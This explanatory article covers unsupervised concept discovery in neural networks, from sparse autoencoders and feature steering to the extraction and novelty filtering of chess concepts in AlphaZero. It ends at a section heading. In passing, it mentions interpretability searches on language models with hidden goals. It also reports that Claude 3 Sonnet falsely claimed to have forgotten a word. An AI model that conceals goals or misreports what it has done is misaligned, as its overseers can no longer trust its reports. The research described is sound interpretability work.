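# Unsupervised discovery of concepts that researchers did not anticipate

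## What counts as an unanticipated concept, and how a search without labels works

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer works from that list. Engineers set up the training but do not assign meanings to the numbers, so anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its outputs has to work out afterwards what the numbers stand for. Researchers call this work interpretability.

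Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of interpretability methods. A concept is a unit of knowledge, or a quality that an input may have, such as "mentions a bridge" or "contains a bug". A researcher records a network's activations on many inputs and runs an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in the activations, without human labels for the concepts sought. A person or, often, a language model then examines the inputs behind each pattern and describes what they share. Researchers hope that some patterns will correspond to concepts nobody had thought to test for. They have run such searches on the chess program AlphaZero, on language models with hidden goals, on collections of news headlines, and on models of proteins and genomes.

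### Testing for a chosen concept, or searching for whatever recurs

The more familiar method starts from the concept. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model registers positive sentiment gathers sentences, marks each one as positive or not, and records the model's activations on all of them. The next step is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest kind, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, writes as

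$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations. According to the survey, an inaccurate probe could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

Probes need labelled data, so they restrict the analysis to concepts that somebody has already defined and annotated (*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, 2021). A probe can also be inaccurate, and mislead researchers, if its labels divide things up slightly differently from the network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of one of Anthropic's language models, gives the example of Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello.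 One group expected the network to represent "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but found no simple pattern for either. A second group then found simple patterns for "the player to move has a piece here" and "the other player has a piece here".

Templeton and colleagues add, correctly, that an unsupervised method would not have started from the mistaken assumption, but people in fact solved the Othello puzzle by thinking of a better concept.

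Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say researchers can probe a network, by proposing roles and looking for the parts that fill them, or search it, by splitting it into parts and then asking what role each one has. Neuroscientists have argued over the same choice. Buzsáki (2019), in *The Brain from Inside Out*, calls research "outside-in" when it takes existing ideas and looks for their place in the brain, and "inside-out" when it starts from the brain's own activity. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, illustrates his complaint about outside-in research with a thought experiment in which a brain scan shows three sites that change during a test of greed. Colleagues can still object that the test measured avarice or stinginess, because the word "greed" came from ordinary speech and nothing guarantees that the brain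 has a matching mechanism.

### Activations, features and directions

An inside-out search mostly fails if it goes through the network one neuron (a single position in the list of activations) at a time and checks which inputs drive its number up. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a very small language model and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which no single concept covers.

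Their proposed explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If the list of activations is treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, each concept corresponds to a direction in that space, which need not run along any axis. A space with thousands of axes has only as many perpendicular directions as axes, but it has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions are enough to tell concepts apart when few concepts apply at once, which is usually the case, since a sentence about tax law, for example, is rarely also about guitar repair.

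Bricken and colleagues write the idea as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ is the activation for one input, $b$ is a fixed starting point, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how far to travel along that direction. A feature is the number $f_i$: it rises when some pattern is present in the input. The direction $d_i$ becomes a concept vector once somebody takes it to stand for a concept. (The literature is loose here. Bricken and colleagues call the direction itself the feature.)

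A network may not consist of such directions. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether features are real parts of a model or a convenient description of it after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that some models represent some concepts in other ways, which a search for directions will miss.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers must now find the directions using only a large set of activations. Older statistical tools such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, which rules them out if superposition is right. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the first.

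An autoencoder learns to output a copy of its own input. In the classic design the middle of the network is narrow, so that the copy has to pass through a compressed summary. An SAE reverses this. Its middle is wider than its input, often many times wider, but only a few positions in it may be active at once. It has two parts. The encoder computes the features,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

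where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

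The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the active features, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. The search is unsupervised because the loss contains no labels, and the target for each activation is the activation itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use a loss with these two terms. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest features for each input.

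Without a sparsity penalty, the choice of dictionary would be arbitrary, because a rotated dictionary could rebuild the activations just as well. The penalty favors dictionaries that can rebuild each activation from only a few directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation $(1, 1)$. A dictionary containing the two axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, rebuilds the activation exactly with two features of size 1, so the penalty, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, is $1 + 1 = 2$. A dictionary containing the diagonal direction $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$ also rebuilds it exactly, but with one feature of size $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The diagonal therefore has the lower loss, and training moves towards it.

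The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction. Without it, an SAE could keep the copy perfect and reduce the penalty to almost zero by using a direction of length 100 and a feature of size 0.014.

Whether the diagonal is the right answer depends on the data. Suppose the first neuron stands for "red" and the second for "round". If every red thing in the data is round and every round thing is red, only one quality varies, and the diagonal describes it better than the axes do. If the data also contains red squares, with activation $(1, 0)$, and blue circles, with activation $(0, 1)$, the axis dictionary rebuilds each of these with one feature and a penalty of 1. A dictionary of diagonals needs two features for each, both of size 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. With room for three directions, the dictionary with the lowest total penalty has separate entries for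 "red", "round" and "red and round", though a person listing basic qualities would probably leave out the third.

What looks like an error by an unsupervised method may only be a mismatch with the researcher's own list of concepts. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* describes five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on artificial data built from pairs of known features. They overwhelmingly learned the pairs, and only one of the five recovered even a single original feature. Commenters replied that the data always contained both members of a pair in equal amounts, so the pairs were its natural units, and the experimenter largely agreed about that first dataset. In a second experiment, the two amounts varied independently, and the SAEs learned pairs even more cleanly. One commenter argued that this too was a success, since nothing in the data could have revealed which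 axes the experimenter had in mind.

That defence does not cover every case. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that an SAE recovers artificial features perfectly when they occur independently, but distorts them when one occurs only alongside another. For example, "short" starts with S, so an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by including "starts with S" in its feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. The general feature then represents words that start with S, except "short". This would look like a strange new category but would be a by-product of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, therefore offers the case for sparsity as an intuition and does not claim a proof that SAEs recover the true features.

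The method works at scale, at least in that it finds many features people can recognise. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries missed up to 35% of it and any concepts represented there. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

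### From a number to a name

An SAE produces a value for each feature but no description of what the feature represents. There can be millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers automate the labelling. They give a language model the texts on which a feature is highest, often alongside texts on which it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they have a language model mark which other texts contain the proposed concept, then measure how well the marks agree with the feature's values.

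Templeton and colleagues examined one feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label very well, while weaker ones shifted towards other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the study, objects to naming features after their strongest activations, since this one is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had defended the focus on strong activations because these affect the model's behaviour most. Both points can be true, but the objection matters more for discovering concepts. If the weaker activations followed a pattern that people have no word for, a label based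 on the strongest ones would hide it.

Labels are also likely to sound familiar because the language model that writes them uses vocabulary it learned from people. A feature with no short description in that vocabulary is likely to get a vague label or a poor score, and a researcher who sorts by score may never look at it.

A label is a guess about what a feature responds to. To test whether the feature also affects what the network does, researchers use steering. They add a vector to the activations, or hold one feature at an artificial value, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected from the label. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The researchers found that it was also active on similar mistakes in two other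 programming languages, and on division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on a misspelling in an English sentence, so they labelled it "code error". Forcing its value up on a correct program made the model produce an error message, and forcing it down on a faulty program made the model give the output that the program would have had without the fault.

This is decent evidence for the label, because the label came from texts in which the feature was active, while the test that forced an error message used text in which it was inactive. It does not show that the label is complete. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many other features in the model also represent errors in code.

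The same study compared features with directions computed from labelled examples. For a few concepts, the researchers took the few examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive examples. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and they could not steer the model with most of them. They acknowledge that the comparison is hardly fair to probes with so few examples, and simple probes have outperformed SAEs in later evaluations on larger sets of labelled data.

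### Two meanings of "discovery"

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept those later results and argue that the strength of SAEs lies in discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. A footnote defines an unknown concept as one that the researcher "cannot specify" in advance as the answer to the question at hand, though the researcher may understand it well once it appears. In their example, a researcher asks which qualities of a news headline attract clicks and finds that surprise is one. The researcher already knew what surprise is, but not that it attracts clicks.

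A finding of this kind is an unexpected answer. The word "discovery" also suggests something stronger, a new category, meaning a grouping that experts in the field did not already use, whether or not anyone can put it into words. Writers on SAEs often fail to separate the two. Templeton and colleagues say that their method can uncover "abstractions or associations" that researchers might not have predicted. An unpredicted association between familiar things is an unexpected answer, while an unpredicted abstraction could be a new category. Their example is an unexpected answer. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply, and when they increased the feature's activation, the model instead gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Internal conflict is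 a familiar concept, but few people would have thought to look for it at that point.

Sharkey and colleagues mean the stronger sense when they argue that a network that outperforms human-designed tools in some science must represent something about the world that people do not yet know. But one of their own examples does not meet that sense. A small network trained to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) turned out to use a Fourier transform, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The Fourier transform has been known for two centuries, but researchers did not expect to find it in a network that does addition.

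The distinction matters because the two claims need different evidence. An unexpected answer is fairly easy to check. Once somebody has named surprise, other people can label headlines for surprise and count the clicks without relying on the SAE, as Peng and colleagues point out. Even an unreliable feature does little harm if the hypothesis it suggested survives such a check. A new category is harder to check because nobody can label the data until they have grasped the concept. Other evidence is needed, such as whether experts can learn to use the category, or whether it matches something that can be measured independently of the network. That evidence also has to rule out artefacts like the one that left a hole at the word "short".

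Peng and colleagues define concepts through descriptions in natural language. This definition suits their purpose, but it excludes any category that nobody can describe.

### Where people shape the search

An objection to the inside-out programme in neuroscience also applies to searching without labels. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, a reply to Buzsáki, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) argue that nobody studies a piece of brain activity without background knowledge that makes it worth studying. They think a purely inside-out approach is an idealisation that hardly ever occurs. Part of this objection doesn't apply to an SAE, because it sorts without anyone's list of concepts. But the people who run it make decisions before and after the sorting, and each decision affects what they can find.

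A finding can still be valuable despite such decisions. For example, a researcher can decide to study clicks without foreseeing that surprise would matter. But the more a decision narrows the possible results, the less of the result we can attribute to the search. Researchers make these framing choices at five points.

1. Data. Researchers choose which inputs to run through the network and which layer to record. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations have one.

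2. Contrast or training objective. Researchers decide what the algorithm will treat as a pattern. In some methods this is a contrast, for instance between a model before and after further training, and whatever the two versions share stays out of sight. In an SAE it is the loss: the penalty is what turned two axes into one diagonal in the example above. Templeton and colleagues set its weight at 5 and said that they had little confidence that their objective was the best one.

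3. Filter. From thousands or millions of features, researchers pick a few to examine. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it felt, and discarded every feature that was also active on a question about the weather. The remainder included features for ghosts, for robots and for being trapped. The researchers did not choose ghosts, but they did choose the weather, and a question about another person's feelings might have removed a different set.

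4. Label. A person or a language model puts the feature into words, and the words can claim too much, as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" does for the many weak activations on other subjects.

5. Test. Researchers decide what would count as confirmation. Templeton and colleagues measured whether the texts that activate a feature fit its label. They found it much harder to measure the reverse, whether texts that fit the label activate the feature, and left that largely for later work. A feature could therefore do well on their ratings and still be silent on most instances of the concept whose name it carries.

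## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

Chess is a convenient place to look for concepts that people lack. Players have studied the game for centuries, so it is fairly clear what experts already know, and the best programs have been stronger than any human since the 1990s. DeepMind's program AlphaZero is especially suitable because it started with only the rules and learned everything else without seeing a human game.

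### How AlphaZero learns and plays

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random moves and improved by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it beat a world-champion program in each game.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a system with two parts. One is a neural network, which takes a position $z_0$ and computes two outputs:

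$$(p, v) = f_\theta(z_0)$$

The policy $p$ gives a probability for each possible next move. The value $v$ is the expected result of the game, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The other part of AlphaZero, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible moves and replies from the current position. It uses the policy to choose which moves to try and the value to judge the positions they lead to, and it returns most often to the moves that look best. The search ends with a visit count and an estimated value for each move it has tried.

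The search chooses better moves than the policy would alone, so the policy can improve by learning from the search. After each batch of self-play games, the training program adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to the search's probabilities and $v$ closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next searches.

### A search for concepts that people already had

McGrath and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, mainly asked whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that chess players have names for. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring qualities such as king safety and mobility, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe on the network's activations from up to 100,000 positions in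 human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this at every depth in the network and at many points in its training.

The researchers found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. Probe accuracy typically stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. When they fitted piece weights to AlphaZero's value estimates, the weights settled near the values in chess manuals, which AlphaZero had never had access to.

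In the trained network, accuracy usually rose through the first ten or so of its 20 main blocks and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a different chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy dropped to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, whose contents the paper calls "alien representations". That term may be too strong, because the probes may have been too simple for those layers, and a deep layer might drop a familiar concept because the network has already used it.

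Probes for labelled concepts can also lead to unexpected findings, at least through their errors. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black stood to lose a queen in an exchange of pieces. The researchers hypothesised that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to look ahead, because its search continues until the exchange is over.

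McGrath and colleagues tried one unsupervised method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the activations by adding together a limited number of patterns. They could interpret some patterns but could not explain most of those in the later layers. They ended by asking whether it was possible to go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

### From a line of play to a vector

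Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Five of the six authors had worked on the earlier study. Their longer preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gives some settings that the main text of the published article leaves out.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in AlphaZero's activations can represent. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps with some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. The paper focuses on concepts that explain plans, such as the idea behind a sequence of moves that slowly brings the pieces to better squares.

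Instead of training an SAE, they set up a separate small problem for each vector they wanted, starting from a single chess position. From that position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play, meaning the moves it expects from both sides. It also produces inferior lines that it visited less or valued lower. If the preferred line serves some purpose, such as making the pieces more active, then whatever stands for that purpose in the activations should be higher along the preferred line than along an inferior one. So they look for the vector $v$ that solves

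$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, no longer the value estimate. The activations after $t$ moves are $z_t^{+}$ on the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ on the inferior one, and $T$ is the length of the line. Each position's score is $v \cdot z$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it sets most of the entries to zero, as the sparsity penalty does with an SAE's features.

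One inferior line leaves too many possible answers, so the researchers add others that branch off later. The full problem is

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

where $j$ is the step at which an inferior line leaves the preferred one. They set $\tilde{T} = T - 5$ so that even the last of these lines runs for several moves. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues give $T$ as 5 or 10. They required a gap between the lines of 0.20 in estimated value, of 10% in visits, or both, to exclude cases where the search had hardly any preference.

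As printed, the problem can be solved by setting every entry of $v$ to zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so every constraint holds, and the sum to minimise is also zero, its lowest possible value. The standard remedy is to require a margin, for example that the preferred line score at least 1 higher. Neither the main text of the published article nor the preprint with its appendix gives a margin or any other normalisation, and AlphaZero's code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. The researchers did obtain useful vectors, so their program presumably ruled out the zero vector somehow. If they used a margin, its size would not matter, because doubling it would double every entry of $v$ and leave the direction unchanged.

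For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and at some step the activations on the preferred line exceed those on an inferior line by $(2, 1)$. With a margin of 1, the constraint is $2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is $v = (0.5, 0)$, whose norm is 0.5. The vector $(0, 1)$ also satisfies the constraint, but its norm is 1. The method therefore picks the first neuron, because its activation differs more between the two lines.

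If the preferred line differs from a second inferior line by $(0, 1)$, the vector must also satisfy $v_2 \ge 1$. The earlier vector fails because it gives these two lines equal scores. The smallest vector that satisfies both constraints is $(0, 1)$, so the first neuron, which had seemed to be the whole explanation, now has zero weight. Schut and colleagues use many inferior lines for this reason, and to make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

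The real problem is far less constrained than the toy example. A vector in layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers searched, has 16,384 entries, one per neuron, while lines of ten moves with a handful of branches give only a few dozen comparisons. With so many more entries than comparisons, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, even if no idea lies behind the moves. So the fact that a vector fits the position it came from is almost no evidence that it represents a concept.

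The researchers also allow for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, by reversing the inequality. This only reverses the sign of every entry in the solution, so the solution doesn't show whether a plan pursues one thing or avoids its opposite.

To check that the optimisation can find real concepts, Schut and colleagues ran it on concepts that people had already labelled. For a concept visible in a single position, they can require $v \cdot z \ge 0$ on each of many positions known to contain it. They report that the method found high-quality vectors from little data. The preprint adds an amplification test, in which they strengthen a concept's vector inside the network. These checks support the claims that the optimisation works and that sparse vectors can represent chess concepts. But they rely on labels that identify which positions belong together. The unsupervised search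 has no such labels, so the filters have to test whether a vector found from one position groups other positions in a meaningful way.

### Filtering by disagreement and by teaching

The researchers applied the first filter before computing any vectors. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, which means the stronger version should score about 61% of the available points in games between them. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions where the two versions' policies disagreed about the best move. According to the preprint, 1,308 games yielded 3,974 positions.

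The reasoning is that anything the network learned so late is probably complex. It need not be new to people, though, because AlphaZero did not learn chess in the order that people did. McGrath and colleagues found that early recorded human games overwhelmingly favored one opening move and that others were added gradually, while AlphaZero began with all moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. They also found that separate training runs could end up preferring different moves. In one well-known opening, two runs gave about 90% of their probability to one reply for Black, and two gave a similar share to another reply that experts consider equally good. A disagreement between two versions could therefore reflect only a preference between equally good moves, though the required gap in value or visits should remove many such cases.

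For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues next looked for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every step. If each step were an independent coin toss, a meaningless vector would pass by chance in about one position in 32 at a depth of five. The true rate is probably higher because successive positions in a line resemble each other. A set of prototypes could therefore be arbitrary, so the teachability filter tests whether another network can learn anything useful from it.

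The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero network and the student is an earlier version. To pick the student, the researchers measured how often the two agree on the best move:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\right]$$

In words, this is the share of test positions $X$ on which the student's policy $\pi_s$ and the teacher's policy $\pi_t$ give the highest probability to the same move. They chose the latest version whose overlap was below 0.2, so that the student could play chess but seemed not to know the concept. They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to reduce

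$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Finally they measured the overlap again, on prototypes the student had not seen. The student never receives the concept vector, only positions that the vector picked out and the teacher's move probabilities for them.

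A weak student could improve with any lessons from a stronger player, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. In the examples they show, students trained on prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first group reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations through self-play.

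However, students trained on the prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes evidently improved their chess in general, so some of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept. The student in these examples was AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. When Kramnik analysed games by a version at a similar stage for McGrath and colleagues, he found that it valued the pieces only crudely. If the two versions are comparable, the student had a great deal to learn besides the concept. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would separate learning the concept from general improvement better than testing on random positions does.

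This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing the student. Many may have been removed without being taught, because no suitable student disagreed with the teacher often enough. The figure may therefore overstate how many concepts could not be taught.

### Measuring novelty

Chess players may already know a concept that passes these tests. To find concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions of each kind through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of each set's activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to reconstruct all the activations in a set, and the researchers treat it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

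| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The difference is smaller at layer 23, in the part that computes the policy. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts absent from human games. They rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, because the inputs from those games span slightly fewer directions than the inputs from human games.

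Two sets of positions can have the same rank at the input but different ranks in a later layer. Suppose each position is described by two numbers, the first being 1 if a king is exposed and the second being 1 if the centre is closed. Suppose also that the human games contain only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while AlphaZero's games also contain $(1, 1)$. Both sets have rank 2. Now let a layer add a third number that is 1 when both facts hold. The human positions become $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, which still have rank 2, but AlphaZero's extra position becomes $(1, 1, 1)$, which raises its rank to 3. The additional direction represents a combination of two familiar facts that does not occur in the human games.

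The novelty score applies the same comparison to each concept vector. The researchers compute a set of perpendicular directions from the activations on human games, $u_i^{h}$, and another from those on AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$. They then measure how well the first $k$ directions of each set can rebuild the vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v, k) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

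The first term is the error that remains after the directions from human games are fitted to the vector as closely as possible, and the second is the same error for the directions from AlphaZero's games. For example, take $v = (0, 1)$ and $k = 1$. If the human direction is $(1, 0)$, it cannot reconstruct any of $v$, so the error is 1. If AlphaZero's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the best fit leaves an error of 0.36. The score is then $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games fit the vector better.

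Using the same $k$ for both sets prevents the higher-rank set from having an advantage just because it has more directions. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. About 24 of every thousand original candidates passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

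Nearly three-quarters of the teachable concepts passed the novelty test, but that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. All the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions computed from those games might well reconstruct them better than directions computed from human games, even when the concept is familiar. A useful check would be to extract a well-known concept, such as king safety, from the same positions and see whether it also passes. The article's main text reports no such check.

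### Absent from human games, or from human understanding

The score measures whether a vector is poorly represented in the activations that human games produce in AlphaZero's network. Humans may still understand a concept that is poorly represented there, or not understand one that is well represented.

People can understand a plan that rarely appears in their games. Strong players foresee and prevent many threats, so positions in which those threats succeed seldom occur. Players may also avoid a well-known plan because they consider it too risky or too tiring to play against a human opponent. In either case, the score could be high for a concept that any grandmaster could explain.

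The filter could also make the opposite error and discard a concept that humans don't know, which may matter more for finding new categories. AlphaZero's network performs the same computation on every position, whoever played the game. Suppose that grandmasters often reach positions with a property that none of them has noticed but that the network represents. The activations from human games would then contain the direction for that property, and the filter could discard the concept as known. The method is therefore more likely to find concepts that show up as unusual positions than unnoticed concepts in ordinary ones.

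Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to judge. They say a new concept may be closely related to general ideas such as sacrificing material, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. They chose a numerical score partly to avoid such judgements. But researchers can use the score to answer only a narrower question about games, and they must still judge novelty when they ask what the concept is.

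In one prototype position, White has a queen and rooks placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. Chess players already know about such manoeuvres but would not expect to use one in this position.

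The researchers also built a graph connecting one group of discovered concepts to labelled ones, based partly on how often they occur together. It linked a discovered concept to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to "recapture". The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the prototypes of a concept have in common, or why they form a distinct concept. The extraction and its filters are therefore better evidence of unexpected uses of familiar ideas than of new categories. Testing whether experts can learn the concepts is more direct. In a small study, all four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying prototypes.

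### Choices built into the search

The extraction used no human labels, but it relied on AlphaZero at every stage. AlphaZero's search determines which line counts as better, and its moves serve as the correct answers for the student. This is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is stronger than any human judge, but it limits the results to concepts that help to win. The method would miss a distinction that the network makes but that does not affect its choice of moves.

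The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts represented in other ways. The preference for sparse vectors is a separate assumption that favours concepts involving few neurons, whereas under the superposition hypothesis, networks spread each concept over a combination of neurons. Sparsity may also tie concepts to particular squares, because AlphaZero's network processes the board square by square, and the 16,384 numbers at layer 19 consist of 256 for each of the 64 squares. A vector with few non-zero entries would then suit a plan around one weak pawn better than a plan that could occur anywhere on the board.

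The researchers also look for a single concept behind each plan, but acknowledge that a plan may have several. The method could then return a blend of them, or only the part that is simplest to express.

The choice of layers affects the novelty claim. The researchers searched layers 19 and 23 partly because late layers tend to hold more complex concepts and to have more influence on the choice of move. This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that human concepts stopped gaining accuracy halfway through the network. But the researchers also chose these layers because AlphaZero's games had a higher rank there than human games. The novelty score compares the same two kinds of games at the same layers, so choosing layers where the difference was already largest made a concept more likely to pass as novel.

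The filters did not require a concept to have a name, and the method does not produce written descriptions. It can therefore find concepts that have no name, but other people have a harder time checking what a vector stands for. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) instead use language models to find and describe properties that appear in one continuation of a game but not in another. They score each proposed motif by how well it generalises to new positions. Their method, BinProp, nearly tripled the average score that the same models reached when simply asked to explain the moves. Anyone can test such a motif on a new position, but BinProp can only find motifs that the language model can put into words.

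## Whether grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts

The teachability filter showed that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a concept's prototypes. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could too, working with four grandmasters who rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players and hold or have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero, so at least one of the four already knew the program well.

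### Three phases and 13 concepts

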